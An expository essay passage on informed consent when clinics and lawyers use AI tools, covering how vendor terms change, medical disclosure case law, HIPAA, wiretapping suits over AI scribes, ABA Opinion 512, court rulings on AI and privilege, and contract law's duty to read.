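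If eight companies each make one change every two years (*k* = 8, *r* = 0.5), the description has about a 37% chance of still being true after three months and a 2% chance after a year. Both inputs are illustrative assumptions, and the result depends heavily on them.

| Companies (assumed) | Changes per company per year (assumed) | Still true after 3 months | Still true after 1 year |
|---|---|---|---|
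| 8 | 0.5 | 37% | 2% |
| 8 | 0.1 | 82% | 45% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 78% | 37% |
| 2 | 0.1 | 95% | 82% |

Measured rates for AI vendors are hard to find, and the nearest evidence concerns websites. Degeling, Utz and colleagues (2019), in *We Value Your Privacy ... Now Take Some Cookies*, tracked 6,579 popular European sites and found that 72.6% of those with existing privacy policies updated them close to when the EU's General Data Protection Regulation began to apply in May 2018. A site can update its policy without changing how it handles data, so this figure isn't an estimate of *r*. It does suggest that changes come in bunches, which the model's assumptions exclude.

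The description is more likely to stay accurate if companies change their terms at the same time. If all eight always did so, perhaps because they depended on the same model provider, the description would have a 61% chance of staying accurate for the year, the same as with a single company. If *r* is about 0.5, the chance for a real chain is probably between 2% and 61%.

Whether the figure is about 0.5 depends on the vendor. The retention answer changed on 9 June, 12 June and 1 July, and possibly again in September, for the imaginary vendor that always used the best available Claude model, but it did not change for one that stayed on an older model. An average would describe neither vendor, so a clinic would learn more by asking its own vendor how it decides when to change models.

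The clinic can also keep its description accurate for longer by making it vaguer. "Companies under contract to us process your recording" would have remained true despite everything Anthropic did in 2026, but it leaves nearly all of the patient's questions unanswered.

### When a change means asking again

Only some changes call for a new conversation with the patient. If the model provider cuts retention from 30 days to zero, the clinic should correct its leaflet, but a patient who accepted 30 days has no obvious reason to object. An increase from zero to 30 days, with possible human review, does call for one, because a patient who talked about drug use on the understanding that nobody would keep her words might have said less, or refused the recording, under the new terms.

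It also matters whether the new terms apply to existing recordings. The clinic can explain the terms at the patient's next visit and let her decide whether to accept them from then on. But she has already spoken in the existing recordings, and using them in a new way goes beyond what she agreed to.

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, has long taken a similar position. In 2004 it settled with Gateway Learning, an educational products company that had promised not to share customers' information, rented it out, and then rewrote its privacy policy to permit this. The settlement required the company to get customers' express agreement before applying a material change to data it already held. In 2023 the FTC brought a similar complaint against the genetic testing company 1Health.io, which had expanded the list of companies it might share data with and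 applied the new policy to earlier customers without notifying them. In February 2024 FTC staff applied the same principle to AI, writing that it may be unfair or deceptive for a company to start sharing data or training AI on it and to tell people only through a quiet, retroactive change to its terms.

That position still appears to stand, though the post was never binding. The position rests on the general ban on unfair or deceptive practices in section 5 of the FTC Act, and the commission took the same view under both Republican and Democratic leadership. It is less clear how willing the commission is to bring AI cases. In December 2025 it set aside an earlier order against Rytr, an AI writing service, citing the Trump administration's AI policy, but that order concerned fake reviews rather than changed terms.

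Anthropic's June rule would probably pass the FTC's test, because the company announced it, applied it only to new models and made customers opt in. Figma's alleged switch is closer to what the FTC warned about. But the test mainly concerns what a company promised its own customers, and the patient is the clinic's customer, not the model provider's. The FTC also generally has no authority over non-profit organisations, which include many American hospitals and schools.

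Under the European Data Protection Board's 2020 guidelines, consent is no longer valid if the processing changes considerably, and the organisation relying on it has to ask again. American research rules require researchers to tell volunteers, where appropriate, about significant new findings that may affect their willingness to continue. The American rule is useful for a clinic because it depends on whether a change could affect the person's decision, not on the size of the change. By that test, a clinic would not need to tell patients about a new vendor that never handles the recording, but it might need to tell them about a longer retention period at an existing vendor.

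In California, a change in the vendor's rights can also affect whether the recording was lawful. Farley and Saladrigas describe *Valencia v. Invoca*, in which a federal court in November 2025 let a wiretapping claim proceed against a company whose AI analysed customer service calls. The court asked whether the company was capable of using the calls for its own purposes, even if it never did. Other courts have required actual use, and the ruling came early in the case. Under the *Valencia* approach, though, a scribe vendor that gave itself the right to train on recordings could become a third party to the consultation from that day, even if it never used that right. Patients who had agreed to a note-taking tool might then also need to consent to a third party listening.

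With eight companies and an assumed rate of 0.5 relevant changes per company per year, some relevant term changes every three months on average. Patients who got a new consent form each time would soon stop reading it. The clinic could send fewer forms by asking only about changes that a reasonable patient might refuse. To do that, it needs the vendor to report changes to the model, retention and training, not only new subprocessors.

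## What medicine requires patients to be told

Even a clinic that heard about every change at its vendor would have to decide which ones to mention to patients. Courts have faced a similar question about surgery since about 1960 and have adopted two main standards. Under the professional standard, a doctor must tell the patient what a reasonable doctor customarily would. Under the patient standard, the doctor must disclose what a reasonable person in the patient's position would consider significant. American states divide roughly evenly between the two, according to *Informed Consent and Medical Artificial Intelligence* (Cohen, 2020).

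The leading American case for the patient standard is the D.C. Circuit's *Canterbury v. Spence* (1972). Jerry Canterbury had an operation for back pain, fell from his hospital bed a day later and lost the use of his legs within hours. His surgeon knew that about 1% of such operations led to paralysis, but he thought it bad practice to tell patients this because it might put them off surgery they needed. Most courts at the time would have asked what other surgeons told their patients. The court rejected that test, partly because a supposed custom among doctors might only be a habit of silence, and partly because the decision belonged to the patient. It added that a doctor must disclose a material risk even if the patient doesn't ask.

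The UK Supreme Court adopted much the same standard in *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board* (2015). Mrs Montgomery, who had diabetes, faced a 9–10% risk that her baby's shoulders would get stuck during a vaginal birth. Her obstetrician did not mention the risk because women who heard about it tended to ask for a caesarean, and the baby suffered serious harm. The court held that doctors must take reasonable care to make patients aware of material risks, and that neither a signed form nor a barrage of technical detail is enough. It also found it unrealistic to expect patients to ask about risks they may not know exist. Similarly, a patient who assumes that a recording stays on the clinic's computer will not ask which companies receive it.

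### Risks the doctor does not know

In both cases the doctor knew about the risk and kept quiet. The clinic with the AI scribe may not know the risks, because it cannot see the data flows, and the two tests give it little guidance. Both refer to what the doctor "should" know about the patient. For example, if she is already blind in one eye, he should realise that a small risk to the other eye matters more to her than to most people. Neither test covers what he should have found out about the procedure.

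The D.C. Circuit reasoned in a footnote that a doctor cannot disclose a risk he is unaware of, so his silence does not breach the duty to disclose, though he may have breached a separate duty to know about the risk. In 2018 the English Court of Appeal went further in *Duce v Worcestershire Acute Hospitals*, a case about long-term pain after a hysterectomy. Under its two-stage test, medical experts first establish which risks the doctor knew or should have known, and the court then decides whether the patient should have been told about them. Mrs Duce lost, largely because she had not shown that gynaecologists at the time were generally aware of the kind of pain she suffered.

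That approach could set a low standard for the clinic. If a court asked medical experts what doctors generally know about a scribe vendor's subprocessors, they might have to answer "almost nothing", as the interviews in New York and Toronto suggest.

*Canterbury* contains a better argument for the patient. The court held that the special standard for doctors applies only where the work draws on medical skill, and that ordinary reasonable care governs the rest. Reading a vendor's list of subprocessors takes no medical skill, so even if doctors generally don't read such lists, they may still have a duty to. On this view, a clinic that could have looked up the answer is at fault, while a clinic whose vendor refused to answer has at least a partial excuse. Nobody is at fault for an unforeseeable risk. This argument stretches the ruling somewhat, since the court was discussing what doctors tell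 patients, not which contracts they read.

Under *Canterbury*, a patient can recover damages from a careless clinic only if the undisclosed risk came true and harmed her, and if a prudent person who knew about it would have refused. In Lawrence and colleagues' survey, just over half of the patients still agreed to the scribe after reading the longer description. A clinic's lawyer would cite that result, though it doesn't settle what a prudent person would have done. If a patient's recording sits unheard on an unknown company's server for a month before deletion, she has no claim of this kind.

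### Three analogies for an undisclosed company

Cohen asks whether a doctor must tell a patient that an AI system helped form a recommendation, such as advice to have prostate surgery. He concludes that the law usually does not require it, because doctors draw on half-remembered lectures, journal articles and their last thirty patients without listing them, and the AI's output looks like one more input. He then tests this conclusion against three unusual groups of cases. He focuses on how AI influences the doctor, but the same cases can be applied to a company that receives the patient's recording.

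In *Johnson v. Kokemoor* (1996), a patient became quadriplegic after brain surgery, and Wisconsin's highest court held that the surgeon's limited experience with the operation was material to informed consent. Most courts disagree, because they regard only facts about the procedure as material. A surgeon's inexperience makes an operation more dangerous. A clinic that barely understands its AI scribe is also inexperienced, in a sense, but its ignorance of where recordings go makes a leak more likely only indirectly, if it leads the clinic to choose a careless vendor.

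Cases about substitute surgeons fit better. In *Perna v. Pirozzi* (1983), a patient asked for Dr Pirozzi, whose name was on the consent form, but two of his colleagues operated instead. New Jersey's highest court held that a patient has a right to know who will operate. The ruling allows a group of doctors to explain beforehand that any of them might operate, which resembles a clinic telling patients that any of several named companies might transcribe the visit. The analogy is imperfect because patients choose their surgeons but not their transcription companies. Few people would feel deceived if they learned that one cloud host had handled their words instead of another, so long as both did the same job under the same limits.

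*Moore v. Regents of the University of California* (1990) is the closest case to that of a company using the recording for its own purposes. A doctor removed a patient's spleen without disclosing his plan to develop a commercial cell line from its cells. California's highest court held that doctors must disclose research or financial interests that are unrelated to the patient's health and may affect their judgement. Cohen finds this a poor match for AI that helps doctors decide on treatment, because the AI is ideally there for the patient's benefit. That objection mostly doesn't apply when a vendor trains its next product on a consultation, because the training isn't needed to write that patient's note.

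*Moore*, which concerned a doctor who concealed his own plans, still wouldn't cover every clinic. If a hospital gets a cheaper licence because it lets the vendor train on its recordings, it has an interest that it arguably must disclose. A family doctor who pays full price and doesn't know that the vendor trains on recordings has no such interest.

A doctor who uses an AI scribe may not have chosen the vendor. Cohen discusses *Nguyen v. IHC*, a 2012 Utah case in which a hospital let staff use a ventilator that a salesman had brought in for a demonstration. The ventilator failed while staff were moving a child, who died shortly afterwards. An appeal court held that a hospital has its own duty to obtain informed consent when it authorises unfamiliar equipment. Few courts have followed the case, but its reasoning fits AI scribes because a hospital's purchasing staff are far more likely than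 its doctors to have seen the contract.

### Why a note-taking tool may fall outside the doctrine

All of these cases involve treatment, and a scribe doesn't treat anyone. Gerke and Simon (2025) point out in *How Should We Think About Ambient Listening and Transcription Technologies’ Influences* that the legal duty typically applies to a medical or surgical procedure, and some states confine it to surgery and other invasive procedures. If doctors generally need not disclose an AI system that helps them choose a treatment, they are even less likely to have to disclose one that only writes down what they said. Gerke and Simon's argument depends on the tool doing no more than that, so a scribe that suggested diagnoses or drafted prescriptions would be harder to exclude.

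They also point out that a doctor with no legal duty to explain the tool's risks has less reason to learn about them, so she has less to say when a patient asks. The lack of a duty to disclose may therefore be one cause of the clinic's ignorance.

HIPAA applies to the recording but often requires no consent. A clinic may share patient information for treatment, payment and operations without asking the patient. It must have an agreement with the scribe vendor and give patients a notice of its privacy practices, but the notice need not name the vendor. Patients can ask for a list of disclosures, but the clinic can leave out those it made for treatment, payment or operations. A patient could therefore use all her HIPAA rights and still not find out which company transcribed her visit.

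HIPAA requires a signed authorisation for some other purposes, including most marketing and any sale of the data. The form must identify the information, the recipient or class of recipients, each purpose and an expiry date or event. American clinics already have a form that covers several of the patient's questions, but they don't have to fill it in for ordinary use of a scribe.

HIPAA does not apply to properly de-identified data, but Gerke and Simon note that voice recordings are hard to de-identify. The company must either alter the voice or destroy the audio and keep only a transcript, and without the audio nobody can check the transcript for errors. Even then, someone may be able to identify the patient by combining the data with other datasets.

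### Recording laws and the lawsuits

Patients who object to an AI scribe have mostly turned to laws against secret recording. Under federal law and in most states, one participant may record a conversation without telling the others, so the doctor's consent is usually enough. California, Pennsylvania and some other states require everyone's consent to record a confidential conversation. A Californian patient can also claim $5,000 per violation without proving any loss, which avoids the main obstacle to a claim based on *Canterbury*.

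KPBS (2025) describes the allegations in *Saucedo v. Sharp HealthCare*, the San Diego case in which a patient's chart allegedly included a statement that he had consented to being recorded, although nobody had asked him. Jose Saucedo says he learned of the recording when he read the notes from his July 2025 appointment. According to his complaint, an app made by Abridge recorded everything in the room and sent the audio to the company's servers, where its employees could review it. He says the clinic apologised when he contacted Sharp. He filed the suit in late November 2025. Sharp called privacy a top priority and declined to comment on pending litigation, according to a report carried by ArcaMax.

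*Washington v. Sutter Health*, filed in a federal court in California in April 2026, makes similar allegations against Sutter Health and MemorialCare over the same product. Alston & Bird, a law firm, treats it as a sign of growing legal risk for health systems that use conversational AI. The allegations in both cases remain unproven, and no court appears to have ruled on whether the patients consented.

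If Saucedo is right about his chart, the audio would be better evidence of consent than the notes, but patients may struggle to get it. In 2026 a Washington state judge ruled that exam-room audio is administrative and akin to a doctor's handwritten notes, according to the AMA's *Patients don’t have right to ambient AI recordings, court says*. A patient who sues can still demand the recording as evidence, if the vendor hasn't deleted it.

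More suits followed in autumn 2026. *Wiretapping class action targets AI in the doctor's office* (O'Brien, 2026) describes one that relies on Pennsylvania's wiretapping law. Another, against Dayton Children's Hospital in Ohio, is closer to the problem of unseen data flows. According to Van Alstin, in *Children's hospital sued for allegedly sharing patient conversations to train AI model*, the suit alleges that Abridge used recordings of children's visits to improve its products, and that the hospital sometimes left out details about AI training when it asked parents for consent. The parent who brought the case says nobody told her family about the tool at all. The hospital strongly disputes the allegations. Ohio allows recording with one participant's consent, so the parents can't win just by showing that nobody asked them.

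A parent who agreed to a recording for notes and later learned that it had been used for training might find some help in *US v. Hollern*, which Gerke and Simon describe. A chiropractor's patients signed forms that let him record them for medical purposes. He used the recordings to coach other chiropractors in persuading patients to buy long courses of treatment, and a court convicted him under the federal wiretapping law. The patients' permission did not protect him because he had a purpose they had not agreed to. But he knew how he was using the recordings, unlike a hospital that has never asked its vendor about training.

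### Illinois defines consent

In August 2025 Illinois passed a law that bars AI from conducting therapy but lets licensed therapists use it to prepare records. If the tool records or transcribes a session, the therapist must first tell the client in writing that she will use AI and for what specific purpose, and the client must consent. Each violation carries a penalty of up to $10,000.

The definition of consent requires the client to agree in writing by a clear affirmative act, and the agreement must be informed, voluntary, specific and revocable. Accepting general terms of use that mention AI among unrelated matters does not count, and neither does an agreement obtained by deception. A hurried, leading question at the start of a session would fail several of these requirements.

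The law is much less strict about what the client must be told. The legislature listed two things to disclose, the use of AI and its purpose, and a therapist who writes "I use an AI tool to draft my session notes" has stated both. She need not name the vendor or say how long it keeps the audio. A therapist who knows nothing about her vendor's data flows can therefore probably comply, although a client might argue that consent was not "informed" without the vendor's name and retention period, and a court could agree.

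### Where medicine admits that nobody knows

American research rules deal with unknown risks more openly. Under the Common Rule, the federal regulation on research with human subjects, researchers must, where appropriate, tell volunteers that a treatment or procedure may involve risks that are "currently unforeseeable". They must also describe the risks they can reasonably foresee, so this warning does not excuse them from identifying those risks. Before volunteers consent, an ethics board must be satisfied that the researchers have minimised the risks and that the remaining risks are reasonable in relation to the expected benefits.

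A clinic could borrow the wording for risks nobody can yet describe, but not for the vendor's present subprocessors.

A 2018 revision to the rule requires researchers who collect identifiable information to tell volunteers either that someone may remove the identifying details and use the rest in future studies without asking them again, or that this will not happen. A clinic could similarly tell patients whether an AI vendor may reuse their data this way, if it had found out.

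Broad consent goes further, because the person agrees to future studies that nobody has designed yet. UK Biobank, which holds samples and health data from about 500,000 volunteers, works this way. Its participants agreed to health research in general, a committee decides which researchers get access, and anyone can withdraw, though withdrawal cannot undo research that has already used her data. (Whether such consent is morally adequate is a separate question.)

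The Common Rule has its own version of broad consent for stored samples and identifiable information. If someone refuses it, an ethics board cannot later waive the requirement for their consent to the same use. Many American institutions have avoided it, partly because they would have to track everyone who refused. The table compares what this broad consent, HIPAA's authorisation form and the Illinois law require people to be told.

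| The patient's question | HIPAA authorisation | Illinois therapy law | Broad consent under the Common Rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who receives the data? | A named recipient or class of recipients | Not required | Types of institution or researcher |
| For what use? | Each purpose | The tool's specific purpose | Types of research |
| For how long? | When the permission expires, not when copies disappear | Not required | How long storage and use may last, which can be indefinitely |
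| Does it train models? | Only if training is one of the purposes | Only if training is part of the tool's purpose | Only if the types of research include it |
| What happens when terms change? | The patient can revoke permission | The client can revoke consent | The person can withdraw, but may never hear about particular studies |
| Who answers for harm? | Not required, though the form warns that recipients may pass data on | Not required | Whom to contact about harm, not who pays |

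The rules for broad consent require answers to more of these questions than the Illinois law does, even though broad consent covers uses that nobody has yet thought of. Researchers must describe the categories of use and tell people that they may not hear about particular studies, including some they would have refused. A clinic that wanted to copy this would also have to supply the safeguards. "Companies may use your recording to develop health technology" sounds like broad consent, but no committee decides which of the vendor's projects may use the recording, and the patient may have no practical way to withdraw it.

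### When the manufacturer knows and the doctor does not

Sometimes a manufacturer knows about a risk that the doctor doesn't. Makers of prescription drugs and many medical devices must warn about dangers, but under the learned intermediary rule, which most American states follow, they generally warn the doctor instead of the patient. The doctor can weigh the warning against what she knows about the patient and explain the risks that matter to him. He needs her prescription to get the drug, so the information should reach him before he takes it.

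If the manufacturer's warning is inadequate, the rule no longer protects the manufacturer, and the patient can sue it directly. The doctor usually has a good defence, because she could not pass on a risk she had no reason to know about. Responsibility therefore tends to fall on the party that had the information and withheld it.

The patient must still show that a proper warning would have made a difference. Courts have often required proof that the doctor, given that warning, would not have prescribed the treatment. In *Himes v. Somatics* (2024), a case about electroconvulsive therapy, California's highest court held that a patient can also prove this by showing that the doctor would have passed on the stronger warning and that a prudent person in the patient's position would then have refused. Under this rule, the warning counts as information for the patient's own decision, even if the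 doctor would have recommended the treatment anyway.

Nothing equivalent clearly applies to an AI scribe. The rule comes from product liability law, which mainly concerns physical injury, and a note-taking tool is not a prescription product. Suppose the vendor knows that its model provider's staff can read flagged transcripts and does not tell the clinic. The clinic can say it didn't know, and the vendor can say it owed the patient no warning and never promised the clinic one. A drug company that knew of a comparable risk would have had to warn of it, usually on a label that a regulator had reviewed.

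Extending the rule to AI scribes would help, but the doctor may be the wrong person to warn, because she is trained to judge a drug's side effects but usually not a data contract. In *Taylor v. Intuitive Surgical* (2017), Washington state's highest court held that the company that made a surgical robot had to warn the hospital that bought it, even though the company had also warned the surgeon. The buyer of an AI scribe is likewise better placed than the doctor to read the warning and act on it.

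There may also be a case for requiring vendors to warn patients directly. Some courts have required vaccine makers to do so in mass vaccination programmes, because no doctor was making a decision about each person. Clinics often use AI scribes in much the same way, turning them on for everyone without the doctor considering whether the privacy risk is greater for a patient with an abusive husband than for one with a sore knee. If nobody in the clinic is making that judgement, the vendor has a weak argument for leaving the explanation to the doctor.

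## What lawyers must tell clients, and what contract law accepts

The medical cases leave it unclear whether a doctor should have read her vendor's contract. American lawyers have had clearer advice since July 2024, when the ethics committee of the American Bar Association (ABA) published Formal Opinion 512 on generative AI. The committee wrote that, as a baseline, lawyers should read and understand the terms of use and privacy policy of any generative AI tool they use, or consult someone who has, so that they know who can see what they enter. Katten's *ABA Weighs In on Generative AI Use in Legal Practice* notes that ABA opinions are persuasive but not binding, and that state bars and courts may disagree.

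A lawyer's duty of confidentiality covers all information relating to a client's case, not only secrets. Under Opinion 512, she must weigh the risk of disclosure before entering any of it into an AI tool. If the tool learns from what its users enter (a "self-learning" tool), she also needs the client's informed consent, because facts from one case could appear in an answer to somebody else. She needs consent even if only her firm uses the tool, because a colleague might repeat something without realising that it came from a client. She doesn't need consent if she asks the tool for ideas without entering anything about the case.

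Elsewhere in the opinion, the committee wrote that clients must consent before a lawyer enters their information into "the GAI tool", without mentioning self-learning. Business Law Today's *ABA Ethics Opinion on Generative AI Offers Useful Framework* also summarises the advice this broadly. The requirement probably applies only to self-learning tools, because the committee's sentence refers back to the passage on them.

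When the lawyer does need consent, she should give the client her best judgement about why she wants to use the tool and how it would help the case. She should also explain how great the risk is, what kinds of information she would disclose, how others might use it against him, and how likely later users are to get access to it. For example, if she wants a self-learning tool to summarise a client's bank statements for his divorce, she would have to tell him that the tool would take in his business income, that the company trains on what she enters, and that a competitor or his wife's lawyer might conceivably benefit.

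The committee ruled out relying on "general, boiler-plate provisions" in an engagement letter, which sets the terms for hiring a lawyer. A client usually signs the letter at the start, perhaps before the lawyer knows which documents the case will involve or which tool she will use. From "We may use AI tools to assist us", he learns almost nothing on the committee's list. The ABA's model rules define informed consent as agreement after the lawyer has explained the material risks and the reasonably available alternatives. According to the official commentary, a lawyer who doesn't personally inform the client risks that the client knows too little and that the consent is invalid.

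### Explaining a risk that is hard to evaluate

The committee also conceded that the risk of disclosure is hard to evaluate because it is unclear what happens to information "both at input and output," but the lawyer is still supposed to tell the client how large that risk is.

A lawyer can answer much of what a client might ask. She can often find in the contract whether the vendor trains on her inputs, how long it keeps them and which other companies receive them. The words "best judgement" also allow her to tell the client that the vendor refused to answer a question. The risk that a later user will extract the client's information from a model trained on it is harder to explain. She can describe how that might happen, but neither she nor the model provider can reliably estimate how likely it is for one set of bank statements.

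The committee therefore requires consent for the tools whose risks a lawyer is least able to explain. She could explain much more about a tool that doesn't learn, but on the narrower reading she doesn't need to. The opinion gives lawyers a strong reason to keep client information out of self-learning tools, which may be what the committee wanted.

A lawyer who is unsure about a tool can start by investigating it, but there are limits to what she can find out. Robinson (2026), in *Kansas court says an AI agent's folder access was submission*, describes a trademark case that Airbnb brought against Alan Tillman, who was representing himself. A protective order, which limits what each side may do with the other's confidential documents, required him to certify certain safeguards in writing before submitting Airbnb's files to an AI tool, including that he could delete them from the tool. Without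 certifying anything, Tillman gave Codex, an AI agent linked to his ChatGPT account, access to a folder containing the files. He later said he could erase his own folder but could not "independently certify" how the provider's retention and backup systems worked.

On 2 December 2026 a magistrate judge permanently barred Tillman from using AI on Airbnb's confidential material. Tillman had argued that he never uploaded anything because the files stayed on his own drive, but the judge held that giving the agent access was enough. By the same reasoning, a lawyer who opens a client's folder to an agent has probably entered everything in it, even if she never typed a word. She couldn't inspect the provider's backups either, though she might have a contractual promise of deletion.

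She could instead choose a tool with enforceable limits. Magistrate Judge Dominguez Braswell's order in *Morgan v. V2X, Inc.* (2026), an employment case in Colorado, gives an example. Neither side may enter confidential information into an AI tool unless a contract bars the provider from training on it and from disclosing it to anyone not essential to the service. Any essential company must accept equally protective duties, and the provider must delete the information on request. Whoever uses the tool must keep written proof of these terms. Law360's *4 Emerging Approaches to AI Protective Order Language* calls the order's framework the most detailed so far.

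With such a contract, a lawyer could tell a client a lot about recipients, training and deletion without knowing every subprocessor's name. The deletion condition may be hard to meet, because a provider that insists on keeping flagged prompts for misuse checks arguably can't delete everything on request. The order also doesn't require the provider to give notice before changing its terms. Dominguez Braswell acknowledged that her conditions would rule out "most, if not all, mainstream low-to-no-cost AI", and that this puts people without lawyers at a disadvantage.

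Lawyers could also remove identifying details from the data. The model rules let them discuss a case as a hypothetical if there is no reasonable likelihood that the listener could work out the client or the situation. That may work for a routine lease, but it is much less likely to work for the finance director of a listed pet-food company under investigation for fraud, whom anyone could identify from a news search. Removing enough detail to hide him might also remove the facts needed for a useful answer.

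If none of this is good enough, the lawyer can do the work without the tool, which requires no consent to AI. The client may then pay for more of the lawyer's time. Informed consent includes hearing about alternatives, so the lawyer should mention this option and its cost when she asks for the client's permission.

### Too cautious, or too vague?

*ABA Formal Opinion 512*, by the consultancy Clear Guidance Partners, describes the ABA's opinion as part of the legal industry's "extremely cautious approach to AI". Lawyers already keep client files in the cloud and send them by email, usually without asking each client. A self-learning tool differs from these services because it might use one client's letter to write letters for other people, which an email provider doesn't ordinarily do. The risk depends on how often models reproduce their training data. A model is much less likely to reproduce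 a document that appeared once in that data than one that appeared thousands of times, so the risk for a single contract is probably small. Even a small risk may be too much for a client with an unannounced merger.

The term "self-learning" is also less clear than it sounds. Zuva's *ABA Formal Opinion 512*, from a company that sells AI for reading contracts, calls this passage the opinion's "most problematic and impactful section". A lawyer may have to read a tool's terms to find out whether she needs consent, and a changed default can make a tool start learning. That is a real burden for a firm with thousands of clients and several tools, but the firm can avoid most of it by buying tools whose contracts forbid training. It can then check one contract instead of arranging thousands of conversations. Clear Guidance Partners also reports that firms struggle to meet their own data retention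 policies, which makes the committee's caution look more reasonable.

A critic in The National Law Review accepts the general principles in Mississippi's Ethics Opinion 267, including obtaining informed consent where appropriate, but considers the guidance from Mississippi and the ABA incomplete, imprecise or incorrect. The phrase "where appropriate" leaves the hardest part, deciding when consent is needed, to the lawyer.

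State bars don't all use the same test. Florida's 2024 opinion recommends that lawyers get a client's informed consent before using a third-party generative AI program if doing so would disclose confidential information. A lawyer whose vendor stores her documents but never trains on them might therefore ask for consent in Florida when the narrower reading of Opinion 512 would not require it. Internet for Lawyers (2026) reports that Alaska's bar confirmed in April 2025 that lawyers may ethically use generative AI. It also lists guidance from other states and identifies a common theme of keeping client secrets out of public AI models.

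California may go further and address AI in its binding professional rules. In August 2025 the state's Supreme Court asked the bar to consider this, and a committee then drafted amendments to six rules, including those on confidentiality and communication with clients. Bloomberg Law's *California Bar Revises AI Ethics Proposals After Public Feedback* (2026) reports that in June the committee raised the threshold for confidentiality violations. Morris (2026), in *Supplemental Public Comment*, had supported the project but asked for clearer standards on confidentiality and client communication. The amendments are open for comment again until 12 January 2027, according to the State Bar of California's *Public Comment* page.

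### When a judge reads the privacy policy

A judge may consider a vendor's terms even if the lawyer hasn't read them. Attorney-client privilege lets a client keep confidential communications with a lawyer out of court, but the client can lose that protection by sharing them with outsiders. In *United States v. Heppner* (2026), Judge Rakoff counted the terms of an AI service against a claim of privilege.

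Bradley Heppner, a company executive charged with defrauding investors of more than $150 million, used Claude to prepare reports on his defence strategy. His lawyers had not asked him to do this, but he entered some information he had learned from them. FBI agents seized about 31 documents recording these exchanges, and on 17 February 2026 Judge Rakoff held that they were not privileged. One reason was that Heppner had no reasonable expectation of confidentiality, because Anthropic told users in its privacy policy that it collected their inputs and Claude's answers, trained on them, and might disclose data to third parties, including regulators.

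Rakoff did not examine whether Anthropic had trained on Heppner's conversations or shown them to anyone. Cahill's *SDNY Judge Finds Criminal Defendant’s Case-Strategy Communications with Gen-AI Tool Not Privileged* points out that he also didn't address users' ability to opt out of training. The policy wasn't essential to the result, because he held that Claude is not a lawyer and that this alone defeated the claim.

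Law firms might worry more about a footnote. In it, Rakoff wrote that Heppner gave up any privilege in information from his lawyers by sharing it with Claude and Anthropic, as he would have by sharing it with any other third party. But Rakoff left open whether Claude might count as a lawyer's agent if the lawyer had directed its use. A firm may also have a contract that forbids training and disclosure, which would make its position considerably stronger than Heppner's.

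*AI and Privilege After United States v. Heppner* (Curl and Kshirsagar, 2026) argues that the ruling is flawed and threatens the access to legal services that AI can provide. Other courts have been more protective. Gil (2026) reports in the Israeli newspaper *Globes* that a Texas court protected a party's consultations with ChatGPT in a commercial dispute. In *Morgan*, Dominguez Braswell observed that nearly all electronic communication passes through other companies' systems, and asked whether everyone with a Gmail account had given up confidentiality. She followed *Warner v. Gilbarco*, a Michigan ruling that using ChatGPT discloses nothing to an opponent because it is a tool, not a person.

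*Morgan* and *Warner* concern work product, the protection for material prepared for litigation. A party generally loses this protection only by letting an opponent see the material or making that much more likely. Privilege is easier to lose, so the rulings conflict less than they first appear to.

Dominguez Braswell also treated the plaintiff's own notes differently from his former employer's documents. The plaintiff could expect some privacy for his own strategy even in an ordinary chatbot, but he needed contractual safeguards before entering the other side's confidential information. A clinic or law firm is usually in the second position, because the information it handles belongs to somebody else.

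Other judges have made similar distinctions. Smith (2026), in *Jeffries v. Harcros Chemicals Results in Case-Specific Ban on Open-Loop AI Tools*, describes a court that barred open-loop tools for all documents exchanged in a case and required closed systems instead. Smith writes for Everlaw, which sells AI tools to lawyers and so has an interest in the distinction. Bloomberg Government's *Judges’ Public AI Bans During Discovery Zero in on Privacy Risk* reports that judges now consider vendors' terms, which the parties used to sort out between themselves. One court thought such restrictions encouraged the parties to hand over documents more fully, presumably because they had less to fear.

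### Agreement without understanding

Rakoff wrote that users of Claude "consent" to Anthropic's privacy policy, but he made no finding that Heppner had read it. He used the word much as contract lawyers do. A company can generally bind a customer to its standard terms if it gives reasonable notice of them and the customer shows agreement, for example by clicking a button. The customer does not have to understand the terms or even open them.

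The duty to read carries no penalty, but it means a customer can't escape a term by saying that she never read it. *The Duty to Read the Unreadable* (2019) tested the sign-up contracts of 500 popular American websites and found that they were typically about as hard to read as academic articles. Courts routinely apply the duty to such contracts anyway. According to LexisNexis' *Drafting Blunder*, the duty doesn't cover a document that isn't a contract, even if it contains a contractual term. A vendor that stated its right to train on recordings only in a welcome email might therefore be unable to enforce that right.

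In 1960, the American legal scholar Karl Llewellyn offered a justification for holding people to terms they haven't read. He argued that a customer who signs a standard form specifically agrees to the general type of deal and the few terms the parties discussed, such as the price. She gives "blanket assent" to the rest, rather than agreeing to each clause. This assent covers any terms that are not unreasonable or indecent and do not undermine the terms she discussed. Hillman and Rachlinski argued in 2002 that courts should apply the same approach online, along with two traditional limits on what a company can include in a form.

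One limit protects reasonable expectations. In an influential American formulation, a term is not part of the contract if the company had reason to believe that the customer would have refused the deal had she known about it. The other is unconscionability, which lets a court refuse to enforce a grossly unfair term, usually where the customer also had little real choice. Courts tend to be less sympathetic to businesses, such as clinics, than to consumers.

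*The Duty to Make Contracts Understandable* argues that contract law should object when consumers understand none of the terms they agree to, even if every term is fair and they read them all. It considers several objections, including that a duty to make contracts understandable would make them less predictable, that the market will produce clearer ones anyway, and that consumers could end up worse off. For now, the vendor of an AI scribe can usually hold a clinic to terms that nobody there understood.

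Suppose a practice manager clicks "I agree" on the vendor's standard form without reading it, and the doctor later asks a patient whether he minds an AI tool taking notes. The table shows how American law applies to four terms the form might contain.

| Term in the vendor's form | Does it bind the clinic? | Did the patient give informed consent to it? |
|---|---|---|
| The vendor may replace its transcription company after giving notice | Almost certainly | Arguably, if the new company does the same job under the same limits |
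| The vendor may keep the audio for a year | Probably | No, if the length would matter to him |
| The vendor may train its models on recordings | Probably, unless a law or another agreement forbids it | No |
| The vendor may sell recordings to advertisers | Doubtful, because few clinics would expect it and selling patient data generally needs the patient's signed permission | No |

The two standards differ because they protect different things. A vendor with thousands of customers can't check what each of them has read, and it could hardly plan its business if customers could cancel any clause they proved they hadn't read. The clinic can also protect itself by reading the form, hiring a lawyer or choosing another product. The patient never sees the form, yet his permission is supposed to let him decide what happens to his words. Under the reasonable-patient test, a year's storage could matter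 to him even if it is normal in the software trade.

Vendors' terms commonly require the customer to promise that it has obtained all necessary consents for the data it sends. A clinic manager who accepts the terms without reading them may therefore have promised the vendor that patients agreed to uses that neither she nor they have heard of. If a patient later sues the vendor, the vendor may try to recover the cost from the clinic.

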